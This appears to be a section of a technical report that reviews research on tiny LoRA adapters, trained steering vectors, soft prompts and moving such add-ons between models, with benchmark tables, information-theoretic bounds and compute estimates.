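### Why reinforcement learning may need fewer numbers

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the training methods by counting information. They measure the information in a training example by the length of its shortest description, given what the model already predicts. In a worked solution, nothing marks which parts matter. In reinforcement learning, the model writes k attempts at a problem and learns only which were right, so the useful signal is at most

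k × H(R) bits per problem

where H(R) is the uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed. It equals one bit if success and failure are equally likely, and falls to about 0.44 bits when the model is right 91 percent of the time. The model also writes new attempts in every round. Features that lead to correct answers keep coinciding with the reward, while accidents of phrasing cancel out.

Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar calculation for LoRA. Its training run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which provides at most one bit of information per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

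This reasoning works for an adapter with millions of numbers, but not for one with 13. The GSM8K run produced 90,000 attempts, or up to 90,000 bits of signal, while the finished update holds 208 bits, so nearly all of the signal must have been redundant or lost. The information count limits how much the model could learn from the run, but it doesn't explain why 208 bits were enough. Morris and colleagues separately theorize that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, perhaps by giving longer answers.

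Newer experiments also suggest that the amount of signal is only part of the explanation. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model grades every token. In mathematics, this earned rewards about 10 percent higher than direct reinforcement learning with the same number of steps. On the information argument, the method should suit tiny adapters badly, because its signal is much denser than a right-or-wrong score. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) likewise finds that on-policy distillation needs smaller weight changes than reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

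In both on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it wrote itself. In the supervised runs on GSM8K, it had to imitate solutions written by someone else, and Morris and colleagues accept that training on the model's own outputs might have gone differently. The source of the training text may therefore matter as much as the number of bits.

### When larger adapters match full training

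The case for adapters is stronger when they have millions of numbers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by Thinking Machines Lab, compared LoRA at various ranks with full training, using the best learning rate (the size of each training step) it found for each. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, even rank 1 matched the peak score of full training, within the noise. The result held for Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. Adapters of every size tested learned almost as fast as the full model and did about as well on AIME problems outside the training set. Both kinds of training also produced longer chains of reasoning with backtracking and self-checking. Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, now has a guide to reproducing the study, also called *LoRA Without Regret*.

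*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains rank-32 adapters to imitate models that have already had reinforcement learning. For four pairs of models, an adapter with less than half a percent of the model's parameters matched the imitated model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, so a small file could hold whatever those models had gained on these tests.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, in which Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than twelve adapter methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. They concluded that adapters below a certain size can't learn complex reasoning. Their reported averages are higher than the plain means of the six test scores they list, so the table gives both.

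| Training method | Reported average | Plain mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full training | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |

DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of weight vectors separately. The rank-1 adapter produced no gain on either measure, although it had more than a million trained parameters. The standard rank-32 adapter also produced no gain on the plain mean.

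The learning rate may partly explain the disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA consistently needs a learning rate about ten times that of full training. Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout their main comparison and tried only lower values when they varied it, so their small adapters may have been undertrained. The differences are also small enough for noise to matter, since rank 16 did better than rank 32. And a model that has already learned to reason and to present its answers properly has less to gain from a quick correction of format. The comparison is good evidence that tiny adapters don't reliably improve a small reasoning model, but weak evidence for a fixed minimum adapter size.

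Yin and colleagues also saw some variants fail completely. PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, scored an average of 0.2 percent. Yin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs to change the weaker patterns and that PiSSA prevents this. Unstable training seems a likelier cause, because TinyLoRA works only through the strongest patterns and still improves Qwen. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) notes that researchers understand LoRA less well in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, and describes LoRA as matching full training only in certain cases.

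### Where adapters fall short

The clearest weakness of adapters is supervised training on a lot of data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reported that LoRA falls behind full training on very large datasets but preserves more of what the model already knew. Thinking Machines Lab made the limit more precise by training adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on examples of instruction-following and reasoning. The high-rank adapters kept pace with full training throughout, but the low-rank ones began to learn more slowly after a while, and sooner at lower ranks.

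Small adapters can also match full training outside mathematics. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, fine-tuned adapters to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 8 and above still matched full training, but ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind. Thinking Machines Lab cites two rules of thumb that make this plausible: text carries about one bit of new information per token, and a network can store about two bits per trained number. Baseten's 30,000 notes of about 1,000 tokens each would then carry about 30 million bits. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a rank-4 adapter could hold about 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million. This rough calculation is for memorising the notes word for word, which takes more capacity than learning to write them.

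Adapters have limits besides capacity. Thinking Machines Lab found that averaging over many examples in each training step hurts LoRA more than full training, and that a higher rank doesn't help. Adapters also did worse when they changed only the attention matrices and not the larger matrices that process each token separately, even with the same number of trained values.

Full training can also keep a lead in reinforcement learning. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a checkpoint specialised in mathematics, Morris and colleagues reached an average score of 52.8 with 392 trained numbers and 55.0 with 100,352, compared with 59.5 for full training. *MADA-RL* (2026) reports that DeepScaleR, a fully trained version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gained roughly twice as much accuracy as the MADA-RL adapters, which had a sixteenth as many trained numbers. The training methods also differed, so the number of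 trained numbers can't explain the whole gap.

### Programming, databases and robots

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and said that their findings might not extend to fields such as science or creative writing. Zhu and colleagues have since tried TinyLoRA on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries with Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model. They trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter with reinforcement learning, distilled it into a TinyLoRA adapter with 3,984 numbers, and then rounded each number to one of five values. The compressed files range from 428 bytes for programming to 998 bytes for database queries. Across the four kinds of task, the compressed adapters kept 84 to 97 percent of the larger adapter's accuracy.

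Making these files takes more work than their size suggests, because someone has to train the large adapter first. The whole process still takes little compute. For tasks that need only a single answer, both stages together take at most about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP based on the published settings, or about 1/400,000 of the European threshold.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that most of the gain holds on new problems of the same kind. A very short file can't memorise a large training set, so its accuracy on the training problems can't be far above its accuracy on new ones. Leaving out some smaller terms, the difference is at most about

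√(C × ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the length of the file in bits and m is the number of training problems. For the mathematics file, with 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems, this comes to about 8 percentage points. Over the four domains, the full formula guarantees accuracy 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's, with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee covers only problems from the same source as the training set.

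It also doesn't separate skill from format. The largest gain was in database queries, where accuracy rose from 4 percent to 64. The model can query a database for up to five turns, then must put its final query between special markers. An untrained model that scores 4 percent may be able to write good queries but fail to follow this protocol. Learning the format may also explain some of the gain in general knowledge, which included medicine and law. A file trained only on mathematics raised the guaranteed score there to 25.9 points above the untrained model's score. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model medicine, but both domains required it to put its final answer in a box. Better reasoning may also have contributed. Still, a model that reliably follows a protocol is much more useful in an automated system than one that doesn't, whatever their other skills.

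In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) applied TinyLoRA to a simulated robot arm. The robot's 7-billion-parameter model could already do ten tabletop tasks, and they trained it to carry objects higher on two of them. Adding the word "high" to its instructions had almost no effect. An update of 256 numbers raised the carrying height by about 12 centimetres on one task and 13 on the other, and the robot still succeeded 92 percent of the time. It also carried objects 7 centimetres higher on a task it hadn't trained on.

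On the eight tasks left out of training, the same update cut the success rate from 96 percent to 24 percent, and another update with only 64 numbers cut it to 11 percent. A tiny file can therefore badly damage a model's other abilities, even though LoRA has a reputation for preserving them. Tcheng and Zhu reduced the damage from a different 256-number update by applying it at 60 percent strength. Success on the other tasks rose from 54 percent to 93 percent, and the update kept half of its effect on height.

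## What can a steering vector do, and can a skill be moved from one model to another?

A set of steering vectors that fits in 200 KB can raise a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on mathematics tests almost as much as training all its weights with reinforcement learning. People can also convert a vector made on one model for use in another. Converted vectors often get the second model to reason step by step, but they have carried over only a small part of what the strongest reasoning models learn in training.

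### Training vectors instead of weights

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested how much of reinforcement learning's effect steering can reproduce. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, they froze four models and trained only one vector for each layer. They rewarded a model for giving the correct answer inside a box, the notation many maths models use for a final answer. For comparison, they trained rank-4 LoRA adapters and, separately, all the weights in the same way. The table gives scores in percent for models trained and tested on the same dataset, and the last column gives the vectors' gain as a share of the gain from training all the weights.

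| Model and test | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 88% |
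| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 92% |

LoRA beat the vectors in six of the eight cases, probably because an adapter can respond to the input while a vector adds the same thing every time. On MATH, the vectors beat full training of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sinii and colleagues suggest that with so few numbers to adjust, the vectors learned fewer chance patterns in the training set. But they tried only a narrow range of training settings, which may have suited full training poorly. The right settings differ greatly between methods. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), a later comparison on mathematics and science questions, set the learning rate at least 1,000 times higher for vectors than for full training.

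The untrained scores of 0.6 and 1.1 percent on GSM8K are far too low to reflect these models' arithmetic ability. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) got 67.5 percent from the same Qwen2.5-1.5B by asking it to reason step by step and end with a fixed phrase. The two groups scored answers differently, but a good prompt could apparently account for most of the vectors' 73-point gain. On MATH, the same kind of prompt reached 30.8 percent, which leaves about 20 points of the vectors' gain that prompting doesn't explain.

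*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) again compared steering vectors with full training, using a larger Qwen model and the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It averaged scores across six mathematics tests, including AIME and olympiad problems.

| Average of six tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, tokens drawn at random | 14.3 | 11.7 |
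| Original model, always the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| A vector in every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

When software drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the vectors recovered about 96 percent of the gain from full training in both models. The vectors added 14 points for Llama, but the original Llama gains nearly 10 points without an add-on if the software always picks the most likely token, a setting that anyone running the model can change.

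A single vector in one layer also has a large effect. In Qwen, such a vector holds 3,584 numbers and takes up 7 KB. The best ones were in the middle layers and raised the average to about 40. The average was 29.4 with a vector in the last layer and only about 21 with a vector in two of the later layers.

Some evidence comes from outside mathematics. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained only steering vectors in a frozen image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These improved the model more than ordinary reinforcement learning had, both at producing legible text in pictures and at matching people's preferences. The researchers also trained add-ons to imitate models that others had already tuned. A LoRA adapter of the same size was better than the vectors at imitating models tuned with supervised fine-tuning, but not those tuned with reinforcement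 learning. This agrees with the results for tiny adapters, which also did much better with reinforcement learning. Vectors can also help without any training. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) makes vectors by subtracting a model's activations in one language from those in another, and these improved accuracy on cross-language tasks over 19 languages and three models.

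### What the trained vectors change

A vector in the last layer has no later layers to influence, so it can only make some output tokens more likely than others. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly promoted the word "To" at the start of the answer, as in "To solve this problem". Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the original model without a vector. Its average score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama, the word was "Step". When the model always picked the most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, possibly because the vector also disturbs the rest of the answer.

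One layer earlier, the Qwen vector also promoted words about procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", line breaks, and the marks that begin a Python comment, while barely changing which tokens attend to which. The vectors in the middle layers work best, but nobody yet knows how they work. In the 2025 study, Sinii and colleagues compared each vector with the vectors for words in the model's vocabulary. They found words about correctness and checking halfway through Llama, and "because" and "therefore" near the end. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a language model sorted the words into themes and the comparison ignores what later layers do with the vector.

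### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that the same vector could work well on some inputs and badly on others, and that irrelevant features of the input sometimes influenced the result. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors computed from seven kinds of prompt. Each kind moved the model towards the intended answer on average, but moved it the other way in 29 to 43 percent of individual cases. On the six datasets that responded worst, about half of the cases moved the wrong way.

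Whether steering will work is partly predictable. A vector computed from contrasts is an average of many differences, and it represents few of them well if they point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that when the differences agreed more closely, steering worked better and the vector stabilized with fewer examples. Developers can therefore check this agreement before using a vector. Less is known about using vectors for new tasks or using several at once. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested both with writing-style vectors in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, and write that how generally steering works in practice is poorly understood.

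These failures concern vectors computed by subtraction, which nobody had optimised for results. The maths vectors were trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a vector until answers improve, so the failure rates may not apply to them. Still, a model with a higher average score may now fail some problems it used to solve. People who can check an answer and try again, as in mathematics or programming, can tolerate many more failures than people who rely on a vector to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

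### Converting a vector for another model

Steering vectors can be moved without conversion between models that have the same width and number of layers, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct and Math versions. Sinii and colleagues swapped vectors between such models and compared the gains with what each model got from its own vectors. Vectors from the pretrained model gave the Instruct version 74 percent of the gain from its own vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, and 94 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Moving vectors from Instruct to pretrained kept only 28 and 38 percent. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, by about a third of what its own vectors had gained.

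Balasubramanian and colleagues convert the vector for use in other models with a three-step method called UNLOCK. They start with two versions of a source model, one with the skill and one without. They run the same questions through both, record the last token's activations at each layer, and average the differences between the two versions to get a vector v.

The two versions can be a finished assistant and its pretrained checkpoint, or the same model with two prompts. Balasubramanian and colleagues sometimes use the main direction in which the differences vary instead of their average.

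Next, the software needs a map from the source model to the target model. It runs the same questions through the unskilled source and the target, and reduces each model's activations to their k strongest patterns, stored in V_S and V_T. It then finds the small k × k grid W that best predicts the target's reduced activations, X_T, from the source's, X_S:

W\* = the W that minimises ‖X_S W − X_T‖²

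This has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient training. The converted vector is

v′ = V_T W\*ᵀ V_Sᵀ v

The map reduces v to k numbers, translates them, and expands them to the target model's width. The software pairs layers by relative depth, so the middle of one model corresponds to the middle of the other.

Finally, the software adds the direction of v′ to the target's activations at every layer while the model runs. It then scales each result back to the activation's original length, so that only the direction changes.

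The first two steps take about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP with 512 questions of about 150 tokens each, two source models of 4 billion weights each and a target model of 14 billion. This is about one three-billionth of the European threshold. Choosing good settings takes more compute, because software has to generate and score answers for each combination of settings.

Balasubramanian and colleagues propose the Master Key Hypothesis to explain why moving a skill between models could work. It holds that a capability corresponds to a direction in a small part of a model's activation space, and that a linear map can carry that direction into another model. The map contains no information about the skill. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a converted direction can therefore work only to the extent that both models encode the concept along directions the map matches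 up. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this with single concepts. It fits a rotation between two models on one set of words and uses it to carry over vectors for other words, even from language models to image classifiers.

### How much of the skill arrives

Balasubramanian and colleagues first moved the habit of reasoning step by step. For moves within a model family, they computed the vector by comparing one source model with and without a prompt that asks for such reasoning. For the move from Qwen to Google's Gemma, they instead used Qwen's finished chat model as the version with the skill. The target model got only the plain prompt.

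| Target model and test | Source of the vector | Plain prompt | Plain prompt and vector | Step-by-step prompt, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, MATH | Qwen1.5-14B | 8.0 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, MATH | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0 | 31.2 | 26.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
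| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | Qwen1.5-14B | 3.0 | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, GSM8K | OLMo-2-1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |

The vector works even when moved between model families, but it mostly does what a prompt can do. On MATH, the vector raised Qwen1.5-7B's score from 8.0 to 20.1 percent, while asking the model to think step by step would have raised it to 17.9 percent. The vectors also made the models' answers longer, which suggests that they caused step-by-step reasoning.

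The second experiment was a harder test because every model already had the step-by-step prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues subtracted the pretrained Qwen3-4B from the finished 4B assistant and added the difference to the pretrained Qwen3-14B. The 14B model's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, rose from 61.1 to 71.3 percent, higher than the finished 14B assistant's 67.8 percent. The average gain across four maths tests was 6.4 points.

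The finished 14B assistant is a poor basis for comparison, though. The finished 4B assistant, the source of the vector, scored 75.6, and the smaller model is unlikely to be better at mathematics. On another test, Minerva Math, the finished 14B model scored 27.9 percent, below the 34.7 percent of its own pretrained checkpoint. The researchers left out the chat format Qwen used to train its assistants and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered the larger assistant's scores. The gain over the pretrained checkpoint is sound, but it doesn't show that a vector can replace Qwen's further training.

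Less of the skill transferred when the source model was a stronger reasoner. DLER-R1-7B, Nvidia's reasoning model, scored 80.7 percent on AGIEval Math, 32.5 points above the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. Transferring the difference between these two models to Qwen2.5-14B raised its score by at most 5.8 points. Transfer raised the pretrained Gemma-3-12B's score from 33.1 to 33.7 percent at best, while Google's finished version scored 76.7 percent.

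Vectors usually helped more when they were moved from a small model to a large one. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that larger models contain the mechanisms of smaller ones, plus others, so a small model's vector has mechanisms to act on. But part of the reason is that larger models have more to gain, since the step-by-step prompt alone also helped Gemma-2-9B far more than Gemma-2-2B. It is fairer to compare vectors from different sources on the same target model. OLMo-2-7B scored 63.4 percent on GSM8K with a vector from the 1B model and 36.1 percent with one from the 13B model, but the source made little difference on the other two tests.

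The method needs no gradient training or worked solutions, but it needs tuning. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the number of questions, the value of k and the strength of the vector by trying different settings on held-out problems, which requires knowing the correct answers. The best settings varied widely, with k anywhere from 1 to 1,024. Poor settings produced fragmentary reasoning, or reasoning in Chinese when the question was in English. The score of 71.3 is more convincing than most in this respect, because the settings were chosen on a different set of maths problems and stayed the same for all four tests.

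### Soft prompts on a model they weren't made for

A soft prompt fits any model with input vectors of the same width. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used this to move prompts between two models that read pictures and text. For each of 20 datasets, from aerial photographs to sports, the researchers trained one to three vectors for Qwen3-VL-8B on ten labelled images. They then loaded the resulting files, each 18 to 50 KB, unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

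The average score for finding and labelling objects, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 9.9 to 10.7. The newer model gained an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and lost an average of 3.1 on the other seven. The same prompts had added an average of 3.9 points on the original model across all 20 datasets, so about a fifth of the benefit carried over to the newer one. This comparison is rough because most results come from single training runs, which varied by 20 to 28 percent when repeated, and because the researchers had used the test images to choose where in the input each prompt should go. In a second table, they report an average of 11.6 for the moved prompts instead of 10.7 and don't explain the difference.

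In older language models, copying did more harm. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained prompts of 100 vectors on a two-layer compressed copy of Llama-2-7B and loaded them into the full model. The full model did worse with the copied prompt than with no prompt on all four classification tasks. Its accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews, for example, fell from 78.7 to 55.3 percent.

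A short round of further training repaired this. It adjusted the prompt on the large model so that the model's predictions on public texts, and the prompt's effect on those predictions, more closely matched the small model's. Accuracy on film reviews rose to 90.0 percent when the public texts were film reviews from another dataset and 89.3 percent when they were tweets, compared with 94.8 percent for a prompt trained directly on the large model. Public texts from a similar kind of task worked best, and fewer than 100 could be enough. The repair worked less well if the small model hadn't been trained to imitate the large one.

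### Adapters and new model versions

LoRA adapters are harder to move because they attach to particular weight matrices. *Heirloom* (2026), which deals with adapters that personalise a phone's language model, describes an upgrade to a model that can't use the old adapter. The old adapter, a 35 MB file for Qwen3-1.7B, changes matrices in every attention layer. The newer model has fewer layers, and three-quarters of them use a different kind of attention with other matrices. *Heirloom* therefore has the new model learn from the old personalised one, which transfers the behaviour without reusing the adapter.

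If an update keeps the architecture, the old adapter still attaches but may not work. *ReLoRA* (2026) tried adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on versions of the model that were pretrained further on various data, and found that the results depended on the kind of update.

Other researchers convert the adapter itself. *LoRA-X* (2025) trains image adapters that can only strengthen or weaken patterns already in the base model's weights, since related models share many of these patterns. Its adapters kept a learned picture style when moved to smaller versions of Stable Diffusion, while an ordinary LoRA adapter lost it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) converts ordinary adapters between related image models without retraining. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports moving adapters between different model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) by matching the strongest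 patterns in their weights, without training data.

### Tracking a file by its base model

Suppose a developer or regulator keeps a list of add-ons for a particular model. If people load an add-on's file unchanged into a sibling model or a newer version, the list understates where the add-on works. A search for exact copies will still find the file, but the receiving model may behave differently with it, and tests on the listed model don't show how.

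Converting a vector changes all its numbers and usually its length, so a digital fingerprint of the original won't match the converted file. An investigator who suspected a particular source could fit a map between the two models and check whether the vectors line up, but would need both models and the suspected original. Records of training runs wouldn't help, because nobody has trained anything on the target model. Withdrawing a base model wouldn't necessarily stop people from using its add-ons either, if someone had kept a copy of the model or already converted the files.

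For now, conversion loses so much that remaking an add-on is often the better choice. Someone with an open-weight model and the problems used for training can do a run like the one for the 26-byte update in a day or two on a single processor. Conversion is more useful to someone who has the add-on but not its training data.

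## Does the file contain the capability, or unlock what the model already has?

The 26-byte update holds only 208 bits, often less than a line of Python that loads a single software library. It is too small to contain the rules of arithmetic or enough English to follow a word problem, so nearly everything the updated model does must come from the base model. The source of a capability is less clear with larger files, because an adapter of a few megabytes has room for a lot of factual knowledge, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model reasoning abilities that it lacked.

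### Too short to memorise

There are 2²⁰⁸ possible 208-bit files. The base model and the fixed random grids determine how the model would behave with each one, and training only selects one of the files. Zhu and colleagues based their guarantee for compressed files on a count like this.

Suppose someone picks a file without looking at the training problems and then tries it on m of them. The chance that it scores better on those problems than on new ones of the same kind by a margin of ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). Training doesn't pick blindly, though. It searches among all 2^C files of C bits, so the chance that any of them looks this much better than it really is can be as high as

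2^C × e^(−2mε²)

For the 26-byte update, with 7,500 training problems and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 0.3 percent, so the update's accuracy on new problems is almost certainly within 10 points of its accuracy on the training problems. The argument depends on the length of the finished file, not on the size of the adapter used to make it. For a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 40 million bits, the formula rules out no gap between the two accuracies. Zhu and colleagues likewise got no useful guarantee from ordinary rank-1 adapters, even after rounding the adapters' numbers.

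Zhu and colleagues conclude that their compressed files give the base model new capabilities that generalise. The proof supports the claim that the capabilities generalise, but it doesn't show that they are new, because a file that got the model to use an ability it already had would pass the same test.

### The shortest program that does the task

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which abilities and knowledge to use and in what format. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, when they found that 1,000 examples could turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. Supporters and critics have since argued about different claims, partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial".

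Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a length:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model weights θ

For example, T could be the GSM8K word problems and δ an accuracy of 70 percent. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same accuracy without the model. The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many hard tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

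No procedure can calculate these lengths exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways and measured their lengths. Some programs gave the model a prompt with worked examples. Others contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. The rest contained a finished adapter. The researchers compressed the prompts and training examples with the model itself, so text that the model could easily predict took up very few bits.

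Without help, the pretrained checkpoints the researchers tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program brought Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2 percent. Most of those bits are the Python script. Going by the script sizes the researchers list, at most about 1,500 bits are left for the prompt or training examples. Such a short program probably helps partly by providing the answer format, as with the 26-byte update.

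Olmo3-32B gained another six points, reaching 78.4 percent, with a program 275 times as long, at 1.2 million bits. This is consistent with earlier findings by critics of the hypothesis that a little fine-tuning rarely brings out a model's best score. A few hundred bytes can bring out most of a model's performance, but the last few points take much more information.

The next table gives the best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from each of two pretrained checkpoints, and the shortest program they found that reached that score. SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as using no commas.

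| Pretrained checkpoint and test | Best score | Shortest program found |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 625 KB |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 MB |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 GB |

The developers' own further training changed this. With the finished assistants, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 KB) hardly improved the score, and SmolLM3's best result on GSM8K rose to 82.8 percent. The researchers also applied their methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, and it never scored above 1.1 percent on GSM8K. That copy had access to the same training examples and adapters as the pretrained model, so the large difference in score comes from pretraining.

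The 6.2 GB figure for SmolLM3 is almost certainly far too high. It is about the size of one full copy of the model at 16 bits per weight, which suggests that the program contained every fine-tuned weight. But those weights came from training the checkpoint on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. A program containing the compressed dataset and the training script could in principle reproduce those weights by repeating the training, and it would take up about 4 MB.

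All the measured lengths are upper bounds, since someone may find a shorter program. They also leave out the software libraries that the programs call. Counting the libraries, or using another programming language, would change every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily exceed 4,358 bits, so the lengths of the longer programs are more meaningful than those of the shortest. The definition also puts no limit on how long a program runs. Some of these programs train the model when run, so a short program doesn't always mean that the ability was ready for use.

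The results for finished assistants also have a problem, because both developers had included GSM8K training problems and IFEval-style instructions in their further training. This may partly explain why such short programs were enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added tests of translation and logical inference to check for this.

These results help explain the 26-byte (208-bit) update, which started from a finished assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues would also count the script that applies the adapter, which took 8,376 bits in their experiments. With a similar script, the update would total about 8,600 bits, close to the point where longer programs stopped improving finished assistants. Their results suggest that a file this small would leave a pretrained checkpoint well short of its best score. Morris and colleagues improved a pretrained maths checkpoint with 392 numbers, but it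 stayed further behind full training than the assistant did.

### How many facts fit in a file

A model can learn the skills for solving word problems from almost any text, but it can't work out facts such as a compound's boiling point or a treaty's date by reasoning better. If the base model never learned a fact, the add-on or the prompt has to supply it.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2024) trained models on invented facts to estimate how much knowledge a model can store. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even when he rounded each parameter to 8 bits. He estimated that at that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Storing 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the models stored only about 1 bit. A separate study led by Morris estimated 3.6 bits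 per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

The table applies both estimates to add-ons. The last column is a hard limit, because a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits.

| Add-on | At 2 bits per number | At 3.6 bits per number | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-number update | 26 bits | 47 bits | 208 bits |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers | 164,000 bits | 295,000 bits | 1.3 million bits |
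| Adapter with 1 million numbers | 2 million bits | 3.6 million bits | 16 million bits |
| Rank-32 LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B | 162 million bits | 292 million bits | 1.3 billion bits |

A fact that singles out one of a million possible answers takes 20 bits to store. An adapter with a million numbers, a 2 MB file, could therefore hold between 100,000 and 180,000 such facts, while the 13-number update could hold one or two. The lower estimate for the adapter amounts to 2 million bits. As a rule of thumb, text carries about one bit of new information per token, so the adapter could hold the information in 2 million tokens, or about fifteen books of 100,000 words, which is plenty for a specialist subject. Training only the adapter, with 1,000 passes of that text through a 7.6-billion-parameter model, would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 1/160,000 of the European threshold.

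These ceilings are rough because the estimates come from models trained from scratch. An adapter attached to a frozen model may store facts less efficiently, but it may also need fewer bits for a fact that resembles one the base model already stores.

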